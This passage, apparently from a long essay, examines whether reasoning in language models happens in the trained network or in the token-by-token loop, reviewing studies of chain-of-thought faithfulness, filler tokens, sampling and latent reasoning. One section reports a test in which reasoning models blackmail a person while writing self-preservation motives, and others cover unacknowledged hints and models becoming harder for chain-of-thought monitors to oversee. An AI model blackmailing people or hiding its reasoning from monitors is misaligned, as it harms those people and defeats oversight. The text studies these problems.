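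With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier internal states, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. In a separate test, the researchers could often tell from the network's upper layers which of nine concepts they had injected. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an earlier Anthropic study, also reports that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and tell them apart from the text. Part of the rise in "yes" may come from a general disturbance, since the injection also shifted answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. Still, later passes evidently use content in the cache that the words do not express.

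In this experiment, though, the researchers put that content in the cache. In normal operation the cache holds only what the network computes from the text, so it contains no information beyond the text and the weights. The figure of 1.1 million bits per token is the amount of storage those results take up.

This reply is less decisive than it sounds, because the same reasoning would make the chain of thought worthless too. With a greedy sampler, the prompt and the weights determine every later token, so the written steps add no information either. Yet they help a great deal, just as it helps to have 408 written down even though 17 × 24 already determines it. The value of what is carried forward depends on which results later computations can use without recomputing them. The cache keeps very many results, but each is available only above the layer that produced it, while the token makes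 one small result available to every layer.

The objection is partly right, because the text is not a complete record of the thinking. A comparison that needs few sequential steps could take place in the network's activations and carry over in the cache without appearing in the text. But if a comparison needs more than 80 layers in series, some of its intermediate results have to pass through tokens.

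The objection also gives little support to the network view, because the cache is not part of the trained network. The trained network is the same for every user and every question, while the cache exists only for a particular text and grows as the loop runs. If deliberation depends heavily on the cache, that is a reason to count the cache as part of the loop, as the form in which the network holds the context.

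The network may also use the words differently from how a reader understands them. Levy and colleagues imagine a function that computes each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) from the ones before it. The function would work just as well if it added ten whenever it wrote a number and subtracted ten whenever it read one, although the written numbers would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A chain of thought could likewise carry the right results in a form that misleads people. Researchers therefore have to test its effect on later passes by changing it, not just by reading it.

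### What the sampler does

Suppose the network gives "13" a probability of 55% as the next number to try, and "10" a probability of 45%. Once the sampler picks "13", the next pass receives the same token as if the probability had been 99%. Any trace of the near-tie remains only in the cache. Even a greedy sampler therefore turns a slight difference in probability into a definite proposal. Later passes can work out the proposal's consequences and, if necessary, reject it.

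Other samplers add randomness, and a few settings control how much. *Temperature* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. At *T* = 0.5, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 66%, 24% and 10%. *Top-k* keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and *top-p* keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities sum to at least *p*.

A piece of mathematics called the Gumbel-max trick separates the randomness from the commitment. Take the logarithm of each token's probability $\pi_i$, add an independent random number $g_i$ from a particular bell-like distribution, and pick the token with the largest sum:

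$$\arg\max_i\, (\log \pi_i + g_i).$$

Adding independent Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability and picking the highest result selects each token with exactly its original probability. A random sampler is therefore equivalent to a greedy sampler applied to noisy scores. Both select one token at each step, but the noise means that the selected token can differ between runs.

*Soft Thinking* (2025) proposes feeding back a mixture of tokens during the reasoning phase instead of committing to one. The network reads each token *i* as a vector $e_i$, and the mixture is the average of these vectors weighted by the tokens' probabilities $p_i$, or $\sum_i p_i e_i$. In the example, the next pass would receive a blend of 55% "13" and 45% "10".

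The argument for this is that the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains of thought that could lead to it, while an ordinary run follows only one. If the network's output for a mixture of inputs were the same mixture of its outputs for each input, a single run on mixtures would add up all the chains at once. Networks are not linear in this way, so the method can only approximate the sum, and how well it does so is an empirical question.

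Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on three reasoning models. For close to a million steps by one of them, QwQ-32B, they compared the network's predictions after a mixture with its predictions after each of the top two tokens alone. The mixture usually had nearly the same effect as the top token. They also built mixtures of 60% one token and 40% another with a different meaning. Continuations of both tokens were detectable in the first two or three layers, but the first token's continuation dominated in later layers. In practice, soft thinking came close to ordinary greedy sampling.

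The table gives the models' average scores, in percent, on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling | 71.6 | 82.6 | 76.9 |
| Random sampling | 78.5 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| Soft thinking | 72.1 | 80.1 | 79.2 |
| Soft thinking with Gumbel noise | 79.6 | 83.0 | 83.4 |

Randomness improved the scores of two models by six or seven points and barely changed those of QwQ-32B. Plain soft thinking did worse than random sampling on all three models, while soft thinking with noise added to the mixtures did slightly better, by about one point at most. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models on noisy mixtures. It repeats the claim that mixtures explore many paths in parallel, but acknowledges that models cannot use every possible mixture.

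In the models that Wu and colleagues tested, a wider channel did not by itself provide a way to hold alternatives side by side. Those models had learned to read single tokens, so a network trained differently might keep several possibilities open in one vector. The loop does not depend on words, since a system that feeds back mixtures still runs in a cycle and gains just as much serial depth. However, its written text is no longer enough to continue the process.

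### Where alternatives meet

To compare two options, a system has to bring them, or at least its assessments of them, together somewhere. The simplest place is a single text, where later passes can attend to both a failed first step and its replacement. The loop then both holds the alternatives and compares them. But everything the model writes builds on its earlier text, so one bad start can ruin the whole attempt.

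Voting avoids this by starting many times. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency*, in which a model writes many chains of thought for the same question and a program picks the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs a random sampler, because a greedy one would produce the same chain every time. But the model writes each chain without access to the others, and the program counts the answers without using the reasoning behind them. Each chain may contain some deliberation, but Sloman would call the vote proto-deliberative, because it only finds the largest number in a list.

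Tree search compares unfinished attempts. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) introduced a technique of this kind and tested it with GPT-4 on 100 relatively hard Game of 24 puzzles. The model rated each position as "sure", "likely" or "impossible" to reach 24, and the program kept only the highest-rated ones.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Vote over 100 chains of thought | 9% |
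| Tree search keeping the best position at each step | 45% |
| Tree search keeping the best five | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains went wrong in their first equation. Voting could not fix this because most of the chains it counted were bad. The last two rows used the same model and prompts and differed only in the number of positions kept, so they show how much keeping rival positions helped.

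In this version of tree search, GPT-4 rated positions one at a time, and the harness compared them by ranking the ratings. In another version, used for a creative writing task, Yao and colleagues put several plans into one prompt and asked the model to vote for the best. The comparison then took place inside the loop, because the network had the plans together in its context and could take account of their contents.

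These figures are dated, because GPT-4 had no special training in written reasoning, whereas later reasoning models do much of the proposing and backtracking within a single chain of thought. Developers have also added parallel work. Google described Deep Think, a mode it released for Gemini 2.5 in August 2025, as generating many ideas at once and revising or combining them before it answers. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced a version of its Kimi model that can divide a task among up to 100 sub-agents working at the same time. If a model reads the results of parallel work and chooses between them or merges them, the loop compares them as it would compare options in one long text, but if a scoring program chooses, the harness does the comparing. Companies rarely publish enough detail to tell which happens.

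Adding agents does not by itself lengthen the chains of reasoning that bypass the text. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that if agents communicate only in words, the longest such chain in the whole group is still limited to a single pass. If the agents exchanged internal vectors instead, the longest chain would grow with every message that built on an earlier one.

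## Whether the written steps cause the answer

A chain of thought can carry results from one pass to the next, but it may not always do so. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime, and a model writes "91 is 7 × 13" before answering no. The sentence is a *cause* of the answer if replacing it with another, such as "91 has no divisors", would have changed the answer. It is a *true report* if the network reached its answer by finding those factors.

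A sentence can cause the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it, or the reverse. If the network recognised 91 from its training data as a number that isn't prime, the factorisation is correct arithmetic, but it neither caused the answer nor describes how the model got it. If the model looked for factors because the prompt mentioned that a professor thinks 91 isn't prime, the factorisation causes the answer, but the text omits the professor's influence. A model that has already settled on an answer could also write an accurate account of how it did so, without that account causing the answer.

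Most research on this subject asks about *faithfulness*, which means that the text accurately represents the process behind the answer. The loop view doesn't require faithfulness, but it does require that the text affect the answer, because text with no effect cannot be part of what settles it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chain of thought can affect behaviour even if it does not straightforwardly explain what happens inside the model. An outside aid could also affect the answer without being part of the process, so experiments that test for an effect can show that a particular chain fails the loop view's condition, but they cannot establish the view by themselves.

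### Cutting chains short and planting mistakes

The simplest test is to stop a chain early and have the model answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They also planted a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In its original chain, the model calculated 24% of 30% and chose 7.2%. When the planted sentence said 20% instead of 24%, the model continued to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the written number evidently affected the result.

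The complete chain of written steps changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Rewording the chains made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the phrasing. The chains were about four sentences long, and the model had no special training in written reasoning.

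The same tests on reasoning models show where in a longer chain the answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three open models answer after every sentence. A model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it 13% to 23% of the way through the chain, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 43% to 68% of the way through. The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics, each by at most five.

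| Numbers changed | Answer survives changes up to the boundary | Answer survives changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

This is good evidence that the text up to the boundary causes the answer. After the boundary, the model often keeps questioning and rechecking its result, and Scalena and colleagues conclude that this text has little or no influence. That seems a little too strong, because even a genuine check leaves an answer unchanged if it confirms it, as when someone adds up a bill twice. To tell whether the rechecking is genuine, researchers would have to plant a wrong answer before it and see whether the model catches the error. The comparison is also uneven, because the runs with late changes kept all the earlier reasoning, while the runs with early changes lost everything after the boundary. The researchers also kept only chains that had greatly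 raised the model's confidence in its answer, so the figures do not show how often reasoning matters in general.

Corruption tests can exaggerate how much the reasoning influences the answer, because many chains end with a line such as "The answer is 12", which a model can simply copy. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that removing only this line made a 3-billion-parameter model nearly 20 times less sensitive to errors near the end of the chain. Copying may also explain why some of gpt-oss-20b's answers changed after alterations near the end of its chains.

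The tests can also miss real influence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes interventions on single steps, including deletion, that rarely changed the answer because the model could recover it from other steps. Models also correct errors that researchers insert. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), adding random text often made the rest of the chain more than 50% longer, so the insertion clearly affected later passes whether or not the answer changed. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the text has no effect.

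These tests also make poor training targets. According to *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded when truncation changes their answers tend to write shorter, less informative chains. They then rely more on guessing, so their answers change more often, which raises the score even though the reasoning matters no more than before.

### Dots in place of reasoning

A chain of thought also gives the network more positions at which to compute, whatever the words are. To separate this benefit from the effect of the content, researchers replace the reasoning with meaningless *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots. Wei and colleagues, and later Lanham and colleagues, found that dots did not improve accuracy. This was true of the models of the time but is not true of transformers in general.

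In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small four-layer transformer on 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. The strings 15, 42 and 53 do, since 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. With twelve three-digit strings, the network was right 66% of the time when it answered at once, close to chance on this task, and 100% of the time when it answered after a row of dots.

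The dots help because the network can add a different pair of strings at each one. The next layer then detects any third string that completes a pair. The sums exist only in the network's internal vectors, and all the pairs can be processed in parallel. Even with polynomially many dots, a transformer stays within TC0, so dots do not provide the serial computation that written steps can. Dots were also hard to learn to use. When Pfau and colleagues trained networks on chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, the networks failed to use dots in eight of nine runs.

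Some large models now benefit from filler without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 problems such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when they put 100 or more dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. On short systems of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the addition task, but scrambled sequences did worse.

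To test whether the dots carried results, Brauer and colleagues copied the cache at the dots from one question into a run on another. The two questions added the same number to different facts. After the swap, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of next tokens. On the equations task, they also looked at where intermediate values became readable inside the network. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. They caution that this is a visual comparison on one task and doesn't prove that the two algorithms differ.

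Experiments with filler text, such as rows of dots, support the importance of extra computation, but not of written deliberation. If a model compared options while producing a row of dots, the text would only provide room for more computation. A defender of the loop view therefore can't infer from better answers alone that the content of the written steps improved them. To test this, researchers have to compare the written steps with an equally long row of dots, and repeat the comparison for each new generation of models.

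### Training on the wrong traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) give striking evidence against treating a chain of thought as a literal account of how a model reached its answer. They trained networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some networks learned to write only the path. Others learned to first write a record of a search by A*, an algorithm that keeps a list of places to explore and repeatedly tries the most promising one. A third group trained on swapped records, in which each maze was paired with its correct path but with the search record from a different maze.

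On one common type of maze, the networks solved 10.0% without any record, 79.9% with correct records and 83.3% with swapped records. On cave-like mazes, a kind the networks had not trained on, swapped records raised accuracy from 62.1% to 95.4%. The networks trained on swapped records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. When one network trained on correct records went through reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

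Text that looks like a search can therefore greatly improve the answers without being a search of the problem at hand. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, partly because accuracy fell and then recovered as they raised the share of swapped records in training. The records may work as elaborate filler, or they may carry useful information in a form that nobody has decoded. Either way, they can't be read as a comparison of routes, and on the loop view, what these networks write is no reason to call them deliberators.

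The experiment changed the networks' training data, not what they had written when they answered, so it does not show that networks trained on correct records ignore the records they write. Two networks can perform about equally well using different methods. A more direct test would corrupt a correct record during a run and check whether the path changed.

### Resampling one sentence

Planted mistakes are often unlike anything the model would write. *Resampling* avoids this by letting the model itself supply the alternative. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, went back to the start of each sentence in a chain of thought and had the model continue from there 100 times. Some continuations began with a sentence of different meaning. The researchers could then compare the final answers with and without the original sentence:

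$$\mathrm{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid \text{a different sentence}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the model is right 90% of the time after the original sentence but only 50% of the time after a different one, the importance is about 0.51, using natural logarithms.

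This is close to a randomised trial, because all the runs share the same weights, prompt and earlier text, and the sampler's random draws decide which sentence comes next. Any systematic difference in the answers must therefore come from the text written after the runs split. This is better evidence for the loop view than a corruption test, because the causes it identifies are sentences that were sampled in normal operation and then stayed in the context.

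Plans and expressions of doubt, such as decisions to backtrack, mattered most, and calculations mattered less. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursued the answer 20, from five digits at four bits each. But the leading 6 needs only three bits, so the answer is 19. Once a model has decided to check the leading digit, it will probably do the calculation, whatever words it uses. When Bogdan and colleagues instead cut the chain and forced an immediate answer, calculations had the largest effect, because the model could not do them later.

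The study covers only 20 chains, from a 14-billion-parameter model working on ten problems. The researchers chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so the outcome was usually still open when the model began to write. The results show what written steps can do in such cases, but they give little evidence about questions where the answer is never in doubt.

A deleted idea may also reappear a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the whole chain. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone by threatening to reveal an affair. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Their importance was 0.001 to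 0.003, which for a choice with even odds is a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects, so within a single chain the plan can help cause the action while the stated motive has almost no effect.

The source of a replacement sentence also matters. Handwritten sentences left the neighbouring text unaffected in 24.5% of blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model itself produced at that point. The handwritten ones usually had a much smaller effect on the final decision. Older tests that inserted text the model hadn't written have probably underestimated how much models depend on what they write.

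### Hints that go unmentioned

Another kind of experiment changes the prompt and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the change. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that favoured a certain answer. The models followed the bias, but their written explanations gave other reasons. Chen and colleagues extended this to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

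Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not a fixed feature of reasoning models. The rates also depend on how the answers are classified, since three methods applied to the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint the model used is an incomplete report, but it may still affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replaced such chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the chains had influenced the answers. Sampling more chains sometimes produced one that mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning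 it at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was hidden in the formatting, extra attempts hardly raised that chance, which looks more like a real failure to report.

Macar and colleagues have the most direct evidence of how an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written steps. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint, and had the model complete the chain 100 times. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This frequency usually rose gradually, and no single sentence was responsible. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, was 30% rarer when the model had seen a hint.

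In the new prompt, the hint could act only through the words it had helped to produce, because the network computed a fresh cache from the hint-free text. This is a clear case of text that causes an answer without fully showing where the answer came from. The researchers chose problems on which the hint was effective, so the result shows that this happens but doesn't measure how often.

How much an omission matters depends on what the chain of thought is for. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers sets the goal of "thought logging", a running record of all of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals, suppositions and similar states, and considers chain of thought as one method that might contribute to it. For that purpose, a missing hint is a serious gap. On the loop view, the text doesn't have to be a log. Someone who favors a conclusion because of flattery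 and then argues for it on paper is still deliberating, even though the bias isn't written down.

### Where the written content matters

The written steps affect the answer most clearly when a model can't reach it directly and later steps need the results of earlier ones. The purest example is keeping track of five objects as they are rearranged, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter model studied by Lanham and colleagues behaved on four tasks that are more ordinary. The last two columns are averages over all the places where they cut the chain or planted a mistake.

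| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Answer changes after a cut | Answer changes after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the logic questions, the chain often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so written steps can influence an answer without making it much more likely to be correct.

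Difficulty depends on the model as well as the task. After reasoning, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the large one did on seven of the eight tasks. Both models relied more on their written steps as sums got harder. As models improve, and some solve hard problems without written steps, the text may stop mattering for a given task.

Larger and more recent models show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared exam questions that mostly need recall with graduate-level science questions that need several steps. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B usually had the answer almost from the start. Stopping the chain once an internal probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On the science questions, the answer emerged more gradually, and stopping early saved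 up to 30%. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence also shifted a lot. Scalena and colleagues found that model family affects when the answer emerges more than difficulty does, so one can't tell from the task alone whether a chain contributes to the answer.

How much a written step affects the answer also depends on how closely the steps rely on each other. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), corrupting one kind of late step lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average, but by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems in which each step relies closely on others.

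Of the results here, those of Scalena and colleagues on mathematics problems come closest to the working definition of deliberation. In many of gpt-oss-20b's chains, the model became confident of one answer, gave it up and settled on another. These chains averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. When the model restarted a problem, it mostly considered the same wrong answers at similar points in the chain.

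## The case for placing deliberation in the trained network

Even when the written steps determine the answer, the network had to make those steps probable. When gpt-oss-20b abandoned a wrong answer halfway through a chain of thought, the sampler picked the tokens from probabilities that the weights had produced. On the network view, deliberation happens in the network as it computes those probabilities, and the text is something like a notepad.

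The better version of this view is that the network deliberates over many passes, just as a person can deliberate for an hour although no single moment of brain activity contains the whole process. A cruder version, that each pass deliberates by itself, is implausible for long plans because a pass has fixed depth. A person may take notes while deliberating, but the notes have no effect until someone reads them. Likewise, a chain of thought has no effect until the network processes it.

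### One loop, many networks

The loop takes about ten lines of code, and the same ten lines can run a model that produces nonsense or one that solves competition problems. If one model deliberates well and another badly, the difference seems to come from the weights.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared pairs of models in a way that nearly isolates the effect of the weights. One pair is Qwen2.5-32B, a *base model* with no special training in reasoning, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which other researchers made by training Qwen2.5-32B further. Both could write up to 2,048 tokens per problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the base model got 61.1% right and the further-trained model 95.8%. The base model used a greedy sampler and the other a random one, but that difference could hardly explain a gap of 35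 points.

This is good evidence about what makes one model better than another, but weaker evidence about where the deliberating happens. If a gardener plants different seeds in the same soil, all the differences in height come from the seeds, but the plants still need the soil to grow. Changing the loop while keeping the weights fixed can also affect performance. The large model that Lanham and colleagues studied did much better at algebra when it could write out its steps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, although it uses more computation. Better weights and a longer run of the loop can therefore partly substitute for each other.

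### Steps and plans inside a pass

What a model computes before it writes anything also supports the network view. Introducing its research on how its Claude models work internally, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the strategies a model learns in training are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word. Some of these computations turned out to contain intermediate steps.

For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* reports that when a model was asked "What is the capital of the state in which Dallas is located?", researchers found internal activity representing that Dallas is in Texas, which the model then linked to the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. When they replaced the activity for "Texas" with the activity for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language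 Model*, a reader's review of the study, rightly calls this test convincing. The model never wrote down the name of the state, yet changing its internal representation of the state changed the answer, as one would expect if it had inferred the answer in two steps rather than memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

Claude also prepares for words it has not yet written. In a forum discussion of the study *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers gives an example of what they call planning on a very small scale. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it must already have settled on a word that starts with a vowel.

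Rhyming verse requires looking further ahead. Claude chooses the rhyme for the end of a line before starting the line, then writes towards it. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and Claude had prepared "rabbit" for the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes them as saying this demonstrates "both planning ability and adaptive flexibility".

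The question about Dallas involves no alternatives, so answering it does not require deliberation. The rhyme comes closer, since a word that Claude has not yet written influences the words before it. But we lack evidence that the network compared "rabbit" with "habit" on their merits. "Habit" may simply have been the next most active word when the researchers removed "rabbit", and Sloman would call such a selection proto-deliberative. The plan also covers only the end of the line. Claude still needs a series of passes to write the words before it, and these passes can use the planned rhyme through the cache.

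Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues more generally from such evidence. Extra intermediate computation might improve answers because of what the written words mean, because of how the network's internal states change, or simply because the network can do more sequential computation. Wang thinks the evidence favours internal states. Hidden activity can reveal whether an answer will be correct before the model has written the relevant reasoning, and researchers have improved accuracy by adjusting a few internal features without asking for a chain of thought. More computation alone would not explain why those particular features matter.

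Wang also sets a demanding test for the view that the written content matters most. An experimenter would have to change the meaning of a step, keep the amount of computation the same, and show that the answer changes accordingly. Most studies fail this test because a longer chain adds both content and computation. The resampling experiments by Bogdan and colleagues come closer, but the chains can still differ in length after the replaced sentence.

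Wang's argument counts against treating the words alone as the reasoning, but even if it is right, it does not quite establish the network view. The internal states Wang has in mind may be spread across many layers and many positions in the text. Like the cache, they belong to a particular run and not to the trained weights, and during a long chain of thought many of them depend on tokens the sampler picked earlier. Someone who thinks the whole loop deliberates could therefore accept most of Wang's argument.

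### Harder problems without written working

Recent tests have weakened the reply that a model might plan a rhyme internally but still need to write in order to solve anything difficult. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student who is strong at mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any previously tested model had solved would take about six minutes.

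These times estimate how difficult the problems are for people, not how long the model took or how many steps it went through. A student might spend half an hour on approaches that fail, whereas a network trained on many similar problems may recognise a good approach at once. The result could reflect a lot of internal comparison or very little. Still, it shows that a problem being hard for people doesn't mean a model has to write in order to solve it.

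The improvement seems to come largely from the network. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base models have lower *perplexity*, a measure of how well a network predicts text. For a text of *n* tokens, the formula is

$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1 \dots s_{i-1})\Big).$$

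Perplexity measures how well a network predicts a text, and lower is better. If the network gives every token that actually comes next a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4; if it gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Researchers measure it on existing text, so no sampler picks tokens and none of the network's predictions go back into the context. Perplexity therefore describes the network on its own, and it helps to predict how well the model will reason without writing out its steps. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between the two.

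OpenAI found that changes to the network's design can also help. According to a press report that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly within a single pass and so has an internal loop.

### What training puts into the weights

Developers usually turn a base model into a reasoning model in two stages, as described in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). They first train the model to imitate long chains of thought, then apply reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example. In the second stage, the model writes several chains of thought for the same problem, the program checks the final answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful chains more likely.

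DeepSeek's method compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If $r_i$ is 1 when attempt *i* is right and 0 when it is wrong, the attempt receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt scores about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Every token in a chain receives the chain's score, so a sensible objection in a chain that ends with the wrong answer becomes less probable along with everything else in it. Over many problems, however, habits that tend to lead to right answers become more probable.

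Open-Reasoner-Zero's jump from 61.1% to 95.8% on MATH500 came from reinforcement learning, since the model was not first trained to imitate reasoning chains. Venhoff and colleagues asked whether this training had taught the network new ways of reasoning or when to use the ones the base model already had.

The researchers first sorted the sentences in the trained model's chains into 5 to 15 types of step, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal, according to the internal activity that went with them. For each type, they looked for a vector that would make the base model take that kind of step when added to its internal activity. The base model then wrote the solutions while the trained model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activity determined the type of step, and the software added the matching vector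 to the base model's activity.

The table shows the results for the pair of 32-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Base model | Base model with added vectors | Trained model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Further problems like those in MATH500 | 65.7% | 80.6% | 95.9% | 49% |

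Across four pairs of different sizes, the method closed about 76% of the gap on average while changing the base model's activity at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The type of step mattered. On the two pairs that the researchers examined more closely, random step types closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, and vectors in random directions made the base model worse than it was with no vectors.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a network when to use abilities it already has. But the same method closed only 11% of the gap for models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains. This suggests that imitation had taught them new ways of reasoning, although the researchers accept that their search for vectors may just have worked less well on these models. All the tests were in mathematics.

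Learning when to use these abilities is a significant addition, because much of good deliberation is knowing when to doubt a result or drop an approach, and in this experiment the trained model was consulted at every token. Both the abilities and the timing are in the weights, which is enough for the network view. However, checking a result or backtracking requires something to check or backtrack from, and in a long chain of thought that is usually something the model has written.

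Training can also remove the need to write out intermediate steps. In 2024, Deng and colleagues started with models that wrote out every step of a calculation. They gradually deleted the steps, starting with the earliest, and kept training the models until they could go directly from the question to the answer. GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy. Training it directly on questions and answers had failed for numbers longer than four digits.

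This is probably the clearest evidence that the same task can move from the written text into the network. It fits the limits on what a single pass can compute, because multiplication, unlike tracking cups through a long shuffle, has a known fast parallel method. The small network also still wrote its answer one digit at a time, with another pass for each digit.

Later methods often keep intermediate steps but don't express them in words. *RuPLaR* (2026) describes a general shift from written chains to latent reasoning, and *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) uses latent reasoning to reduce computation. A model that feeds its internal vectors back as input instead of words still uses a loop.

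### Having a skill and using it

The evidence from training shows that the skills of deliberation are largely in the weights, but not that the weights themselves deliberate. A chess player still has the skill of playing chess while asleep, but playing a game takes an opponent and a sequence of moves. Similarly, a file of weights on a disk isn't deliberating, even though it may contain everything that distinguishes a good deliberator from a bad one. Running the network once can use some of its skills, but revising a proposal over several hundred tokens requires the loop to supply a proposal to revise.

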